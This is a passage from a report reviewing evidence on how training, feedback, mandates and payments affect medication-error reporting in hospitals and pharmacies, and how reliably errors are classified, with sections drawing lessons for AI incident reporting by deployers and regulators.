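Training has somewhat better evidence. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* compared a control group with residents (doctors in specialist training) at a hospital that ran a safety course. The hospital's residents filed 19 reports in the eight months before the course and 44 in the eight months after it started, and reporting stayed at that level for another eight months. The control group's own accounts of their reporting didn't change.

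However, the number of residents who said they had reported anything did not rise significantly, so the course may mainly have encouraged people who were already willing. Residents who had not taken the course also reported more. They may have learned from their colleagues, or something else at the hospital may have changed.

*A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents* describes a similar rise elsewhere, from 15 to 29 reports a month, which lasted for nine months after a four-month campaign ended. With the less conventional approach in *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game*, reporting among junior doctors changed significantly at one hospital but not at the other. At the second hospital, almost three quarters said they discussed their concerns informally with others, so a lack of formal reports did not mean they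 kept those concerns to themselves.

### When prompting produced fewer reports

Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, tried to fix several problems together at a large Los Angeles hospital. Nurses choose one kind of medication error to focus on, learn to write more informative reports about it, and get reminders to file them. Investigators then look into the causes, and the nurses hear what will change.

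In a first test on two wards in 2019, reports rose from four to ten a week, and the share that were near misses rose from 6% to 47%. The researchers then refined the scheme and tested it on another ward, where nurses chose to focus on errors involving the automated cabinet that dispenses medicines. Medication error reports there fell from 48 in the six months before the test to 41 during the six-month test, and reports about the cabinet fell from 18 to 8.

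The training in writing didn't seem to help either. The 48 earlier reports listed 53 contributing factors, such as interruptions or poor equipment, and the 41 later ones listed 39, which is slightly fewer per report. Nurses' estimates of the time a report took rose from 10 minutes to 15.5. One ward is too small a test to show that the scheme fails, and Seferian and colleagues did no statistical testing.

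The investigators identified 21 factors behind the cabinet errors. Seventeen came only from interviews with nurses, one came only from a written report, and three came from both. Interruptions at the cabinet were so common that nurses saw them as part of the job rather than something to report. In response, the ward put up a "quiet zone" sign and stopped taking non-urgent calls during the morning medication round.

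Seferian and colleagues suspect that nurses told the visiting researchers about problems instead of filing reports, and were franker with neutral outsiders than on a form their supervisors would read. If so, the number of reports fell while the hospital learned more. Seferian and colleagues knew of no earlier randomised trial of ways to improve hospital incident reporting, and they have begun one with 20 nursing units. The trial will also measure medication events, so it may show whether better reporting reduces harm.

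### Comparing hospitals with each other

Surveys cover far more hospitals than the trials, but they can't establish cause. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* (Fujita, Seto and colleagues, 2021) surveyed Japanese hospitals, which received an average of about four reports per bed each year. After adjustment for hospital size and type, hospitals that analysed the root causes of incidents had 1.3 more reports per bed than those with no set method. Hospitals that identified incidents from patients' complaints had 1.2 more, and those that turned reports into manuals or case studies had 0.7 more. Regularly compiling statistics had no detectable association with reporting.

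Staff may report more when they can see somebody using the reports. Or the reports may have come first, since a hospital with many reports has more need of a method for analysing them and more material for a manual. Only 19% of the hospitals replied, and those with active safety programmes were probably keener to reply. Fujita and colleagues also estimated 26 associations, so about one would probably look significant by chance.

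*Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026) reports survey replies from 89 of 117 Italian neonatal units. Units that allowed anonymous reporting had about three times the odds of recording at least five medication errors a year, and those with electronic reporting had almost five times the odds. The higher counts don't necessarily mean that these units made more errors.

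Geography could explain much of the pattern. In the north, 77% of units recorded five or more errors, compared with 19% in the south and islands. Massenzi and colleagues tested each factor separately, so if northern units are also more likely to have anonymous or electronic systems, those systems would look effective even if they had no effect.

### Ranking the features

From strongest to weakest, the evidence supports these features:

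1. Training combined with feedback. Both were in the South Australian package, and training alone has the controlled study of residents. The units there that held at least three feedback sessions produced more reports from doctors than all the others together, though keen units may simply have held more sessions. The Los Angeles pilot counts against expecting much from training everywhere.
2. A short form. Nobody in these studies tested it alone. It was part of the South Australian package, where staff sent 79% of their reports on the single page, even though they could telephone instead.
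3. The option of anonymity. Anonymous reports rose in South Australia, and they were likelier than named ones to concern problems that often implicate line managers. But named systems elsewhere also grew quickly.
4. Rewards. The reported rises are large, but none of these studies had a comparison group, and every hospital changed something else too.
5. Leadership. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a 2026 systematic review, found no study that had followed actual reporting rates as a main outcome. In South Australia, doctors reported more where their department head had attended a course on investigating incidents, but those heads had chosen to go.

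The theories predicted that frightened staff would respond more to feedback and protection than to a shorter form. We can't tell from these studies whether that is true, because the best of them changed all three at once.

### What an AI company could copy

All this evidence comes from healthcare staff, so applying it to AI is an inference. The features are easy to copy. ECRI's replies and the AI Incident Database's leaderboard are already in use, but their use doesn't show that they increase reporting.

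A short form should suit AI deployers better than it suits hospitals. Software can attach the model's version, the request and the output automatically, so an employee only has to write what was wrong. This would avoid much of the usual trade-off between a quick form and an informative one.

Evans and colleagues replied individually only in the most serious cases, about one report in eight or nine, and covered the rest in meetings. Replying to every reporter would go further than this, but it is a plausible extension of the evidence. For an AI deployer, a useful reply may also depend on what the developer is willing to explain. A contract requiring the developer to answer the deployer's questions would probably improve feedback more than a newsletter would.

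Rewards are particularly well suited to mistakes that doctors catch in AI-drafted messages. Once a doctor corrects the message, nothing has gone wrong for the patient, so there is little reason to record the mistake. Calling it a good catch might encourage doctors to record it, and perhaps to read drafts more carefully. Rewarding the most informative catch would be safer than rewarding the highest number, since staff could raise their totals by reporting spelling mistakes.

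The Los Angeles interviews suggest that a deployer that receives few reports could take the cheaper step of asking small groups of employees which AI errors they have stopped noticing because they correct them every day.

AI deployers could also run better trials than the hospitals did. Software can randomly assign half of the teams a short form and the other half a long one, at almost no cost. In a training exercise, the deployer could plant known errors in AI drafts, as researchers did in the simulations that Ratwani cited, and count how many the staff notice and how many they report. That would measure the capture rate directly and show whether a new form, reply or reward had improved noticing or reporting.

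## What happened when pharmacies were required or paid to report

Reporting was voluntary for staff at the hospitals in these trials. Governments and regulators can also require reports or pay for them, and between 2010 and 2018 four of them changed the rules for whole regions. Nova Scotia and Ontario made reporting compulsory, Japan began paying for reports, and the United Kingdom gave pharmacists a defence against prosecution for honest dispensing errors.

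These changes are rough natural experiments. Nobody assigned pharmacies to the rules at random, and neither Canadian province has a count for all its pharmacies from before reporting became mandatory.

### The same duty in two provinces

Nova Scotia's pharmacies send their errors and near misses to ISMP Canada anonymously. They must also assess their own safety once a year and hold a staff meeting every quarter to decide on improvements, and the provincial regulator audits them for compliance. Between October 2010 and June 2017, the province's 301 community pharmacies reported 131,031 events, or about 65 per pharmacy per year, and every pharmacy reported at least once. About a quarter of the events were not medication errors, and excluding them lowers the rate to 48 per pharmacy per year.

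Ontario, Canada, extended a similar duty to all its pharmacies from late 2018, after a pilot with about 100 of them. *Medication errors in community pharmacies* (Ledlie, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 31,768 events reported by June 2021. About 40% of the province's roughly 4,700 pharmacies had reported nothing. Averaged over all the pharmacies and 39 months, the rate is 2.1 reports per pharmacy per year. Leaving out 2018, when few pharmacies had joined, raises it only to about 2.7.

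A pharmacy in Nova Scotia therefore sent more than 20 times as many reports as one in Ontario. Splitting the medication errors by outcome shows where the provinces differ. The Ontario figures here cover only the 30 months from January 2019, which makes the province look slightly better.

| Reports per pharmacy per year | Nova Scotia | Ontario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 39.6 | 1.0 | 38 |
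| Errors that reached a patient | 8.7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Errors that harmed a patient (also in the row above) | 0.46 | 0.16 | 3 |

The ratio shrinks as the error gets harder to ignore. If Ontario's pharmacies simply made fewer mistakes, it should be about the same in each row. The last row is the least reliable because pharmacy staff grade the harm themselves, but the pattern is what we would expect if staff were reluctant to report. Nobody outside the pharmacy knows about a bottle that the pharmacist corrected at the final check. But patients or people acting for them discovered 39% of the Ontario errors that got past the counter, and it is hard for staff to deny an error to a patient who has come back with the wrong tablets.

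### Why Ontario's pharmacies stayed quiet

Ledlie and colleagues suggested that compliance was low because Ontario's programme was new, and they expected it to grow. Some of the early non-reporting did occur because pharmacies didn't yet have the reporting software. Pharmacy Connection's *AIMS Program On Track To Be Fully Rolled Out By Mid-2019* (2019) reported that only about half of the pharmacies had access to it that winter, and a later Pharmacy Connection article said the last ones were expected to get it by the autumn.

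But compliance didn't grow. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *2024 AIMS Annual Data Report* lists 11,974 events from 2,460 pharmacies, and its *2025 AIMS Annual Data Report* lists 11,614 from 2,358. If Ontario still has about 4,700 pharmacies, roughly half reported nothing each year. Both totals are also below the pace of late 2020, when pharmacies reported 3,654 events in one quarter. Near misses fell from 38% of reports in the first three years to about 31% in 2024. The newness of reporting is a poor explanation for that low share too. Alberta made reporting compulsory only in February 2026, and close calls made up almost half of the first reports there, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Learn from close calls and practice incidents* (2026).

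A 2024 evaluation by or for the Ontario College of Pharmacists, the province's pharmacy regulator, found that engagement was "consistently low". It attributed this partly to many registered staff having no way to file a report themselves. Pharmacies also seldom completed the safety self-assessment, and the rules did not specify how often staff should meet to discuss errors. Nova Scotia had settled both points in its standards.

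The legal duty can't fully explain why Nova Scotia's pharmacies reported so many errors. The Tablet's history of Canadian reporting describes a pilot in which 13 pharmacies in the province voluntarily reported 1,544 errors between August 2008 and January 2010. That is about 79 per pharmacy per year, more than the province averaged later. These pharmacies were presumably keen to report, and the duty may still have helped by spreading the habit to others that would never have volunteered.

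Finnish pharmacies must document dispensing errors, but they can do so on paper and choose whether to use the pharmacy owners' national electronic register. *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020* (Mäkinen, Holmström and colleagues, 2024) found that between 59% and 68% of the owners' association's members used the register each year. It received about 5 errors per member pharmacy in 2015 and 2.7 in 2020, counting only errors that reached a patient. The comparable figure for Ontario, where reporting is compulsory, is 1.7, so Finland's voluntary register collected at least as many reports per pharmacy.

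The audits, the quarterly meetings and the wider access to the form are therefore the most likely reasons for Nova Scotia's lead. The province introduced them together, so nobody can say which mattered most. Nova Scotia is also an outlier within Canada. According to The Tablet's *National trends of medication incident reporting* (2025), the national repository received 26,000 reports from more than 1,700 pharmacies in 2024, or about 15 each, even though several of the contributing provinces have their own reporting duties. Being a small province that started early may have helped Nova Scotia, for example if its regulator knows most of the pharmacy managers.

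California's newer mandate looks more like Ontario's. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Executive Officer Report* (2026) mentions 8,911 events from 2,270 pharmacies, about four each, and notes that only 83.3% of the community pharmacies covered by the law had registered to report. The board is trying to persuade the rest to register through education.

### Ontario tries again

Ontario's regulator is rewriting its programme, and the changes take effect in January 2027. Pharmacists and technicians will get their own logins, and pharmacies will have to assess their safety every two years and hold staff meetings every quarter. Pharmacies can choose their own reporting software but must pay for it.

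The college's *Summary of Public Consultation Findings on Proposed Changes* (2025) sorts by theme the only 45 responses it received, nearly all from pharmacists. Many responses raised more than one theme. The most frequent complaint, in 24 responses, was the cost of the software, which the college had not asked about. In 23, respondents doubted the programme's value or disliked the platform, complaining that reports took too long, duplicated existing work or had no proven benefit. Some called the programme a checkbox exercise. People who respond to consultations are not typical, but these pharmacists weren't complaining about blame. In the terms of the earlier model, they saw almost no benefit in reporting, and neither a guarantee of anonymity nor a duty to report changes that.

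The new rules bring Ontario close to Nova Scotia's package, so the figures for 2027 will be a useful test. The college's *AIMS Incident Management Platform Criteria for Pharmacies* says that the college will receive only totals from the national repository, with nothing that identifies a pharmacy. This protects the people who report, but it also means the college can't tell which pharmacies aren't reporting without sending someone to look at their own logs.

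### A few pharmacies supply most of the reports

Among the Ontario pharmacies that reported anything, a quarter filed only one report in more than three years, while the top tenth filed 57.2% of all reports. Ledlie and colleagues give a Gini coefficient of 0.69 for these pharmacies, on a scale where 0 means every pharmacy filed the same number and values near 1 mean one pharmacy filed almost all of them. Including the pharmacies that filed no reports raises the coefficient to about 0.81.

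That top tenth comes to 286 pharmacies, or 6% of those in the province. Even they filed only about 25 reports each a year, half the average in Nova Scotia, so pharmacies that filed no reports don't fully explain Ontario's lower average.

Reporting was uneven in Nova Scotia as well. One pharmacy reported 2,806 medication errors and near misses in under seven years, while another reported one. The top tenth of pharmacies supplied 42.7% of the reports. A single report was enough to count as participation, so universal participation means only that every pharmacy reported at least once.

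One Ontario pharmacy sent 1,280 reports, 4% of the dataset, so its logging habits could skew the totals people use to set priorities. If its staff were especially careful about logging wrong quantities, wrong quantities would look like a province-wide problem. The reports also tended to lack detail. Reporters typically ticked one contributing factor, and 78% of near misses had no record of who caught the error. An analyst would learn from such a report that someone picked the wrong drug, but not much about what stopped the error.

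### Japan pays for reports

In April 2018, when Japan's national scheme had been running for nine years, the government created a supplement to the fee that pharmacies receive for filling prescriptions. For some pharmacies, one of the conditions for receiving the supplement was sharing safety information, which they could do by sending cases to the scheme.

The figures below come from the 2024 annual report of the program's operator, the Japan Council for Quality Health Care (*薬局ヒヤリ・ハット事例収集・分析事業 2024年 年報*, 日本医療機能評価機構, 2025). A "query" is a pharmacist questioning a doctor's prescription, and "dispensing reports" cover the pharmacy's own errors and near misses. The last column is calculated from the number of pharmacies at the end of each year, so it understates the rate in years when many joined late, such as 2017 and 2018.

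| Year | Participating pharmacies | All reports | Share that were queries | Dispensing reports | Dispensing reports per pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8,700 | 4,939 | 27.5% | 3,561 | 0.41 |
| 2017 | 11,400 | 6,084 | 36.7% | 3,823 | 0.34 |
| 2018 | 33,083 | 79,973 | 63.8% | 28,715 | 0.87 |
| 2019 | 38,677 | 144,848 | 78.1% | 31,487 | 0.81 |
| 2021 | 43,166 | 127,937 | 82.6% | 22,031 | 0.51 |
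| 2024 | 47,449 | 113,185 | 82.8% | 19,304 | 0.41 |

Reports rose 24-fold in two years, an increase no hospital campaign has come close to matching. The money may not explain the whole increase. The council also credits a government strategy for pharmacies from 2015 and a committee report from March 2017, which made participation in the scheme an official measure of the profession's progress. The timing partly supports this. Pharmacies sent 1,988 reports in January 2018, about four times the monthly average for 2017, three months before the supplement began. However, some pharmacies may have reported more because they expected the supplement.

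### The December rush

The monthly figures for the rest of 2018 are much clearer evidence that the payment increased reporting. According to the council's twentieth report on the scheme, *薬局ヒヤリ・ハット事例収集・分析事業 第20回報告書* (日本医療機能評価機構, 2019), it received between 3,000 and 4,000 reports a month from March to July. It received 8,860 in October, 12,719 in November and 24,021 in December, and December alone accounted for 30% of the year's reports.

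The rush came from a deadline rather than an increase in pharmacists' errors. According to a notice from Japan's health ministry, *疑義解釈資料の送付について（その10）* (厚生労働省, 2018), pharmacies that relied on the scheme to qualify for the supplement needed to have a case on file by the end of December. So many were trying to register that approval was taking several months, and on 18 December the ministry gave those still waiting until the end of March. The case still had to date from 2018.

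At least 13,896 of the 24,021 reports received in December, or 58%, were about events from earlier months. The council also sorted the cases it received in the second half of the year by the month in which they happened, and only 10,125 had happened in December. Staff were searching their memories or notes for something to send. Such reports still have some value, but a pharmacist who writes up a July mix-up in December will probably have forgotten how many people were waiting and who interrupted.

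The habit has lasted. In 2024 the scheme received 7,872 reports in January and 15,298 in December.

Most pharmacies also did roughly what the rule required and no more. In the second half of 2018, 18,399 of the 33,166 participants sent between one and five reports, and 12,622 sent none. The split in 2024 was similar, with 27,579 sending one to five over the whole year and 17,075 sending none, although some of those that sent none may have closed. The council removed about 1,500 closed pharmacies from its list that June. The ministry wanted proof that a pharmacy had reported, so reports after the first earned no extra money.

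### Other people's mistakes

The payment changed what pharmacies reported as well as how much they reported. In 2016 nearly three quarters of the reports were about dispensing, but by 2019 nearly four fifths were queries about prescriptions.

The ministry's notice helps explain why. The form for claiming the supplement includes a question about "pre-avoid" cases, a Japanese term for harm that a pharmacist's intervention prevented. A pharmacist who phones a doctor about a doubled dose has such a case. The mistake was the doctor's, reporting it reflects well on the pharmacy, and the pharmacist has probably already made a note of the call. Reporting that the pharmacy itself put trazodone in a tramadol bottle takes the same effort but is more embarrassing.

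Pharmacists judged that 67% of the queries they made in 2024 had prevented harm. Most often, the doctor cancelled a drug or switched to another one. A national collection of queries could show which pairs of drugs doctors keep prescribing together by mistake.

But pharmacists see the prescription and not the consultation, so the council's form asks them for the *presumed* causes on the clinic's side. Their usual answers, that somebody had not checked the prescription or had not talked enough with the patient, are guesses. Reporters were also much less forthcoming about their own part. In 352 of the 93,715 reports in this category, pharmacies admitted that they should have queried a prescription and didn't, and in 235 they admitted that their query was mistaken. Together these make up 0.6% of the reports.

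Nova Scotia's pharmacies, which were required to report but not paid for it, linked only about 11% of their medication errors to prescribing. The comparison is rough, because Canadian pharmacists may not think of an ordinary call to a doctor as an error report. Still, a difference that large suggests people report whatever the scheme's sponsor chooses to count.

Paying pharmacies increased the total number of reports they made about their own errors, which was five times as high in 2024 as in 2017. Nearly all of the increase came from recruitment, since four times as many pharmacies were taking part. The number of reports per pharmacy more than doubled at first, then fell year after year, and by 2024 it was back at 0.41, the same as in 2016.

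The decline could mean either that pharmacies lost interest or that they made fewer errors. In Finland, reported errors fell by 46% between 2015 and 2020, and Mäkinen and colleagues attribute much of this to software that compares the scanned package with the product chosen on screen. That software would not have caught the technician who typed "tra", because the wrong box would have matched the wrong choice on the screen. Without an audit of Japanese pharmacies, we can't separate the two explanations. The pharmacies that joined for the money were also probably less keen than the volunteers of 2016, which would lower the average even if nobody changed their behaviour.

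### Too many reports to read

In January 2019, the council replaced its six-monthly statistics with a fuller report that also analysed cases by theme, so that pharmacies would get lessons sooner. The next issue, in March, had statistics but no analysis. The council explained that it had received 59,389 cases in six months, compared with 6,084 in all of 2017, and that studying them individually would take too long. It also asked pharmacies to fill in the causes and planned improvements, which some had left blank.

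So readers learned less from the scheme when it had more material than ever. The setback was temporary, and in 2024 the council analysed four themes and published 35 cases with commentary, roughly one for every 3,200 reports it received.

The other 3,199 are worth collecting partly because rare problems are hard to detect in a small number of reports. Pharmacies sent 21 reports in 2024 involving Mounjaro, an injectable diabetes drug that had recently come onto the market, and the council made new drugs one of its themes. At the 2016 volume, with the same mixture of reports, the scheme would have expected about one, too few for an analyst to see a pattern. There is much less reason to collect so many reports of familiar errors, because the ten-thousandth account of a wrong strength probably adds little to the first hundred.

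### A defence for British pharmacists

The fourth change removed a threat of prosecution. In 2007 Elizabeth Lee, a locum pharmacist at a supermarket in Windsor, dispensed propranolol, a heart and blood pressure drug, to a 72-year-old woman who should have had prednisolone, a steroid. The patient later died in hospital. Lee pleaded guilty to a labelling offence under the Medicines Act 1968, and in 2009 a judge gave her a three-month suspended prison sentence. In 2010 the Court of Appeal replaced her conviction with one for a different offence under the Act, and her sentence with a £300 fine.

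Other pharmacists were alarmed by how little the prosecution had to prove. Supplying the wrong medicine was a crime even if the pharmacist had been careful, so anyone who reported their own dispensing error was in principle admitting a crime. After years of lobbying, Parliament approved a defence that came into force in April 2018. It protects staff at a registered pharmacy who acted professionally and did not know about the error when they made it. If the pharmacy finds out later, it must normally make sure the patient is told promptly. The defence does not cover gross negligence manslaughter.

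In the model of the reporting decision, the April 2018 defence should lower the chance of punishment and so increase reports. There appears to be no published count of English community pharmacies' reports before and after that date that could test this. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because England had begun making quality payments to pharmacies a year or so earlier, partly in return for written safety reports, and started replacing its national reporting system in 2021. The defence also rewards pharmacies for telling the patient, not for filing a report, so a pharmacist could meet every condition without filing one.

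### What AI regulators should expect

Most of the AI laws require reporting without paying for it, so the Canadian provinces are the closer comparison, and their experience suggests that many companies will report nothing. Silence will be hard to interpret under the European and Californian rules, because the threshold for reporting in both is roughly serious harm, and an honest developer might have nothing to report for years. Silence would be more revealing if near misses also had to be reported, because a busy pharmacy or a company whose model answers millions of questions will have made errors even if it reports none all year.

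Nova Scotia's audits could carry over to AI quite easily. Without reading the reports, an inspector could check whether a company keeps a log, whether the staff who see failures can write in it, and whether anyone meets to discuss the entries. Thousands of businesses deploy AI, so a regulator could still see the common failures even if those businesses reported as little as Ontario's pharmacies did. But there are only a handful of leading developers, and if one of them reported nothing, the record could lack a large share of all AI use.

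Uneven reporting will also make the companies that report most openly look the most dangerous, particularly in a public register. A regulator could make this less misleading by publishing how many organisations reported nothing, as the Japanese council does, next to the totals.

A December rush is less likely under the present laws, because their deadlines run from when an incident happens or is discovered. Companies will probably file many reports on the last permitted day instead, some of them incomplete. The Japanese pattern would appear if a government tied a yearly benefit, such as eligibility for public contracts, to proof of having reported. Companies would then send a few old and harmless cases just before the cut-off. Most of this could be prevented either by accepting only cases reported within, say, a month of discovery or by giving each company a different renewal date.

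Any such benefit would also attract reports about other people's faults. A hospital would report the scribe software, the software company would report the model underneath it, and the model's developer would report customers who ignored the instructions. All three could be right, but as with the Japanese queries, their reports would be better evidence that something went wrong than of why, because each sender would be guessing about a system that somebody else controls. A form could limit the problem by asking every sender what their own organisation missed. The regulator could then count reports of the sender's own mistakes separately from reports about others, and pay more for them if it pays at all.

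Volume may be the hardest problem to avoid. The Japanese council stopped its analysis because it received 59,389 reports in six months, and software that flags suspicious conversations could produce that many in a day. A language model like the one MIT uses to label incidents, which was not available to the council in 2019, could sort a backlog of pharmacy reports in hours. But if the sender left the cause blank, somebody would still have to contact them and ask. A regulator could base its reporting requirements on the number of cases its staff can follow up properly. It could demand full accounts only of new or serious failures, and collect simple counts and a random sample of the rest.

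## Tests of whether people classify the same error alike

The Japanese council received more reports than anyone could read closely, so analysts have to rely on the categories that senders or coders chose. Those categories are useful only if two people who read the same report would choose the same one. Researchers have tested this for medication errors by giving many people identical cases. People who sort AI incidents have published much less about how often they agree.

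### Nine grades of outcome

The NCC MERP index sorts medication errors by what happened to the patient. The table paraphrases its categories (NCC MERP, 2022) and illustrates each with an invented version of the tramadol mix-up.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Tramadol and trazodone appear together in the drug list |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | The pharmacist stops the trazodone at the final check |
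| C | Reached the patient, no harm | The patient takes one tablet and feels nothing |
| D | Reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or an intervention to prevent it | A nurse checks the patient's blood pressure for a few hours |
| E | May have contributed to temporary harm that needed an intervention | The patient's pain returns and a doctor has to treat it |
| F | May have contributed to temporary harm that needed a hospital stay | The patient gets drowsy, falls and spends two nights in hospital |
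| G | May have contributed to permanent harm | The fall leaves the patient with a permanent limp |
| H | Needed an intervention to sustain life | Paramedics resuscitate the patient |
| I | May have contributed to death | The patient dies |

Some errors don't fit the categories well. If a patient is drowsy for one evening and recovers without help, the temporary harm rules out C and D, but E requires an intervention. An omitted dose counts as having reached the patient, so it can't be a B. H ranks above G, even though a resuscitated patient may recover fully and the harm in G is permanent.

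In 2001 NCC MERP widened the harmful categories to include errors that "may have contributed to" the harm. A grader therefore doesn't have to prove that the trazodone caused the fall. This avoids many unanswerable questions, but graders can differ about what "may have" covers. The council also published a chart of yes-or-no questions to lead graders to the right letter. (Its colours were less helpful. Until 2022, according to NCC MERP, "no error" was red and death was green.)

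The index covers only the outcome, while the council's wider taxonomy records the type of error and its causes separately. Many schemes also record the stage of work at which the error happened, from prescribing to monitoring the patient. An event has one grade but can have several causes. Thomas, Holquist and Phillips (2001) found 341 causes in 265 cases reported to the FDA. Human factors made up 42% of the causes, labelling problems 20% and communication problems 19%.

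Those percentages depend heavily on the coders. If a coder attributes the tramadol mix-up to the similar names, the report becomes evidence for changing labels and software, but if the coder ticks "human factors", the mix-up looks like a problem with the technician.

### How kappa corrects for luck

Suppose two pharmacists sort 200 reports into "harm" and "no harm".

| | Second pharmacist: no harm | Second pharmacist: harm |
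|---|---|---|
| **First pharmacist: no harm** | 125 | 15 |
| **First pharmacist: harm** | 25 | 35 |

They agree on 160 reports, or 80%. But the first pharmacist chose "no harm" for 70% of the reports and the second for 75%, so they would often have agreed even if they had picked at random in those proportions. The agreement expected by chance is

0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60

Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters filled:

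κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5

A common rule of thumb calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all cases fall into one category. In MEDMARX, 97% of errors did no harm. Two raters who each called 97% of reports harmless would agree on about 94% of them by chance. If they actually agreed on 95%, kappa would be only about 0.14, and they would disagree about most of the reports that either of them had marked as harmful.

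### Medication graders on the same cases

In the largest of these tests, the US Pharmacopeia wrote to all 550 MEDMARX contacts, and 101 of these users graded 27 written scenarios. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (Forrey et al., 2007) reports a kappa of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). If the graders had used all nine letters equally often, a kappa of 0.61 would mean that two graders chose the same letter for about 65% of the scenarios.

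Forrey and colleagues randomly assigned the graders to use the index alone, a paper flow chart or a computerised one. The flow charts made no difference. Graders who disagree about whether a patient was harmed will also answer the flow chart's yes-or-no questions differently, so it doesn't help them much. Merging the nine categories into six did improve agreement, raising kappa to 0.74. A hospital that merges categories loses some detail but gets more consistent grades, which seems worthwhile for most purposes.

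Even 0.61 may be too high for everyday reports. The graders were volunteers who already worked with the system, and they graded scenarios written for them, which were tidier than real reports. In *Investigating the incidence, nature, severity and potential causality of medication errors*, researchers in Qatar found that about a fifth of the reports they extracted were duplicates or didn't describe medication errors. Only just over a third of the rest had enough detail for the study.

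Profession also affects how severely people rate an error. Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, asked ten doctors, ten nurses, ten pharmacists and ten pharmacy technicians at a hospital in north-west England to rate nine scenarios on the national reporting system's severity scale. Scores averaged 25 for technicians, 23.6 for nurses, and 19.4 for both doctors and pharmacists. When the same people rated the scenarios again later, some of their ratings changed markedly.

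The doctors were also less likely than the nurses and pharmacists to say they would report the errors. A hospital that persuaded more technicians to report could therefore see its average severity rating rise even if the errors did not change. To compare severity over time, an analyst would need one small group to regrade a sample from each year.

People seem to agree less when they use a more general scheme. Taib, McIntosh and Caponecchia (2012) found that people classified medication errors more reliably with NCC MERP's taxonomy than with one meant for all kinds of patient safety events. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) found relatively poor agreement among nurses who used the US government's general-purpose definitions of harm. AI taxonomies are more general still, since a single set of categories may have to cover a car crash, a deepfake and a wrong medical note.

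### What happened and why

The theories of reporting predicted that people would agree more on what happened than on why. These studies mostly tested severity, so they can't show whether that prediction is right. Some indirect evidence comes from the FDA, which receives more than 100,000 reports of suspected medication errors a year through its adverse event system. Clinicians read each report that comes directly from health workers or the public and code it with terms from a standard medical dictionary. *Exploring opportunities for AI supported medication error categorization* (Fong, Bonk and colleagues, 2022) describes inconsistent and incorrect coding as a known problem and attributes it to overlapping terms, incomplete terminology and people's different ideas of what an error is.

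Fong and colleagues trained software on 11,524 of these accounts to assign 18 of the terms. On average, 92% of the labels the software assigned matched the clinicians', and it found 85% of the labels the clinicians assigned. It did best on "wrong technique in product usage process" and "wrong injection technique", and tended to do worst on the two terms for prescribing errors. An account of an injection error usually describes the mistake itself, but to recognise a prescribing error, the reader has to know what the doctor should have ordered, which is closer to asking why the error happened.

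The software only copied clinicians, so a high score can also mean that it learned their habits, including bad ones. The FDA staff and other stakeholders whom the researchers interviewed preferred to start by using the software to check finished codes rather than assign new ones. That makes sense when nobody has a fully reliable set of answers to train it on.

### What counts as an error

People have to decide whether an error occurred before they can grade it. Published studies have found medication errors in 2% to 75% of cases. In *How are medication errors defined?*, Lisby, Nielsen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the definitions behind such figures and found that the definitions varied widely.

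NCC MERP's definition is one of the broadest, because an event can count even if harm was never likely. Ferner and Aronson's *Clarification of terminology in medication errors* defines an error as a failure in the treatment process that harms the patient or could do so. A vitamin tablet given two hours late is arguably an error under NCC MERP's definition but probably not under Ferner and Aronson's.

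Lisby, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), a Danish team, measured how much the choice of definition matters. In *How should medication errors be defined?*, they asked 25 doctors, pharmacists and nurses to choose among five definitions. The panel chose the one that describes errors as "causing harm or implying a risk of harming the patient". When the researchers applied it to data they had already collected on 64 hospital patients, the number of errors fell from roughly 660 to 144 out of 1,942 opportunities for error, or from 34% to 7%.

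The argument for the narrower definition is that it directs attention to errors that matter clinically. Lisby, Larsen and colleagues (2011), in *Prioritising interventions against medication errors*, also found similar overall rates in a psychiatric hospital (8.0%) and in nursing homes (7.3%), and concluded that the definition was reproducible across settings. That conclusion is too strong, because similar totals don't show that two people would identify the same errors, and the rates for prescribing errors alone ranged from 3.7% to 11.4%.

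The narrower definition also discards information. Five hundred harmless slips may reveal a faulty menu that will eventually cause a harmful slip. A scheme meant for learning can keep the broad definition and mark potentially harmful errors separately.

NCC MERP stated in 2002 that medication error rates are of no value for comparing healthcare organisations, because organisations differ in how they define errors, how they find them, their workplace culture and their patients.

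### Actual harm or potential harm

The NCC MERP index classifies errors by what happened to the patient, while the Danish researchers graded what could have happened. If a pharmacist stops an order for methotrexate, a cancer and arthritis drug, that was meant for methotrimeprazine, the error is category B on the index. If a patient takes trazodone instead of a painkiller and needs treatment when the pain returns, the error is category E. A manager who starts with the worst categories will review the trazodone error first, although methotrexate can kill a patient who takes it by mistake.

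Potential harm is therefore the better guide to what needs fixing. But to grade it, someone has to imagine a patient, a dose and a chain of failed checks, and a pessimistic grader can imagine almost any error causing a death. Actual harm is easier to establish, though it depends partly on luck. Recording the two in separate fields would be better than compromising between them, because a hospital needs a record of actual harm to know how many patients it hurt and an estimate of potential harm to set priorities.

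Researchers who use the same index still confuse near misses with errors that reached the patient. An error that did not reach the patient belongs in category B rather than C. Yet *Patient Satisfaction with Clinical Pharmacist Communication and Its Association with Treatment-Related Problems*, a recent study of Jordanian hospitals, describes categories B to D together as errors that reached patients without harm. Under that description, a bottle stopped at the final check would count as an error that reached the patient.

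Old wording also remains in use. *Additional File 3. NCC MERP Definition of medication error severity*, a supplement to another paper, lists a death only if the error "resulted in" it and omits "may have contributed", which the council added in 2001. Two studies that cite the index can therefore count deaths differently.

### The same disputes about AI

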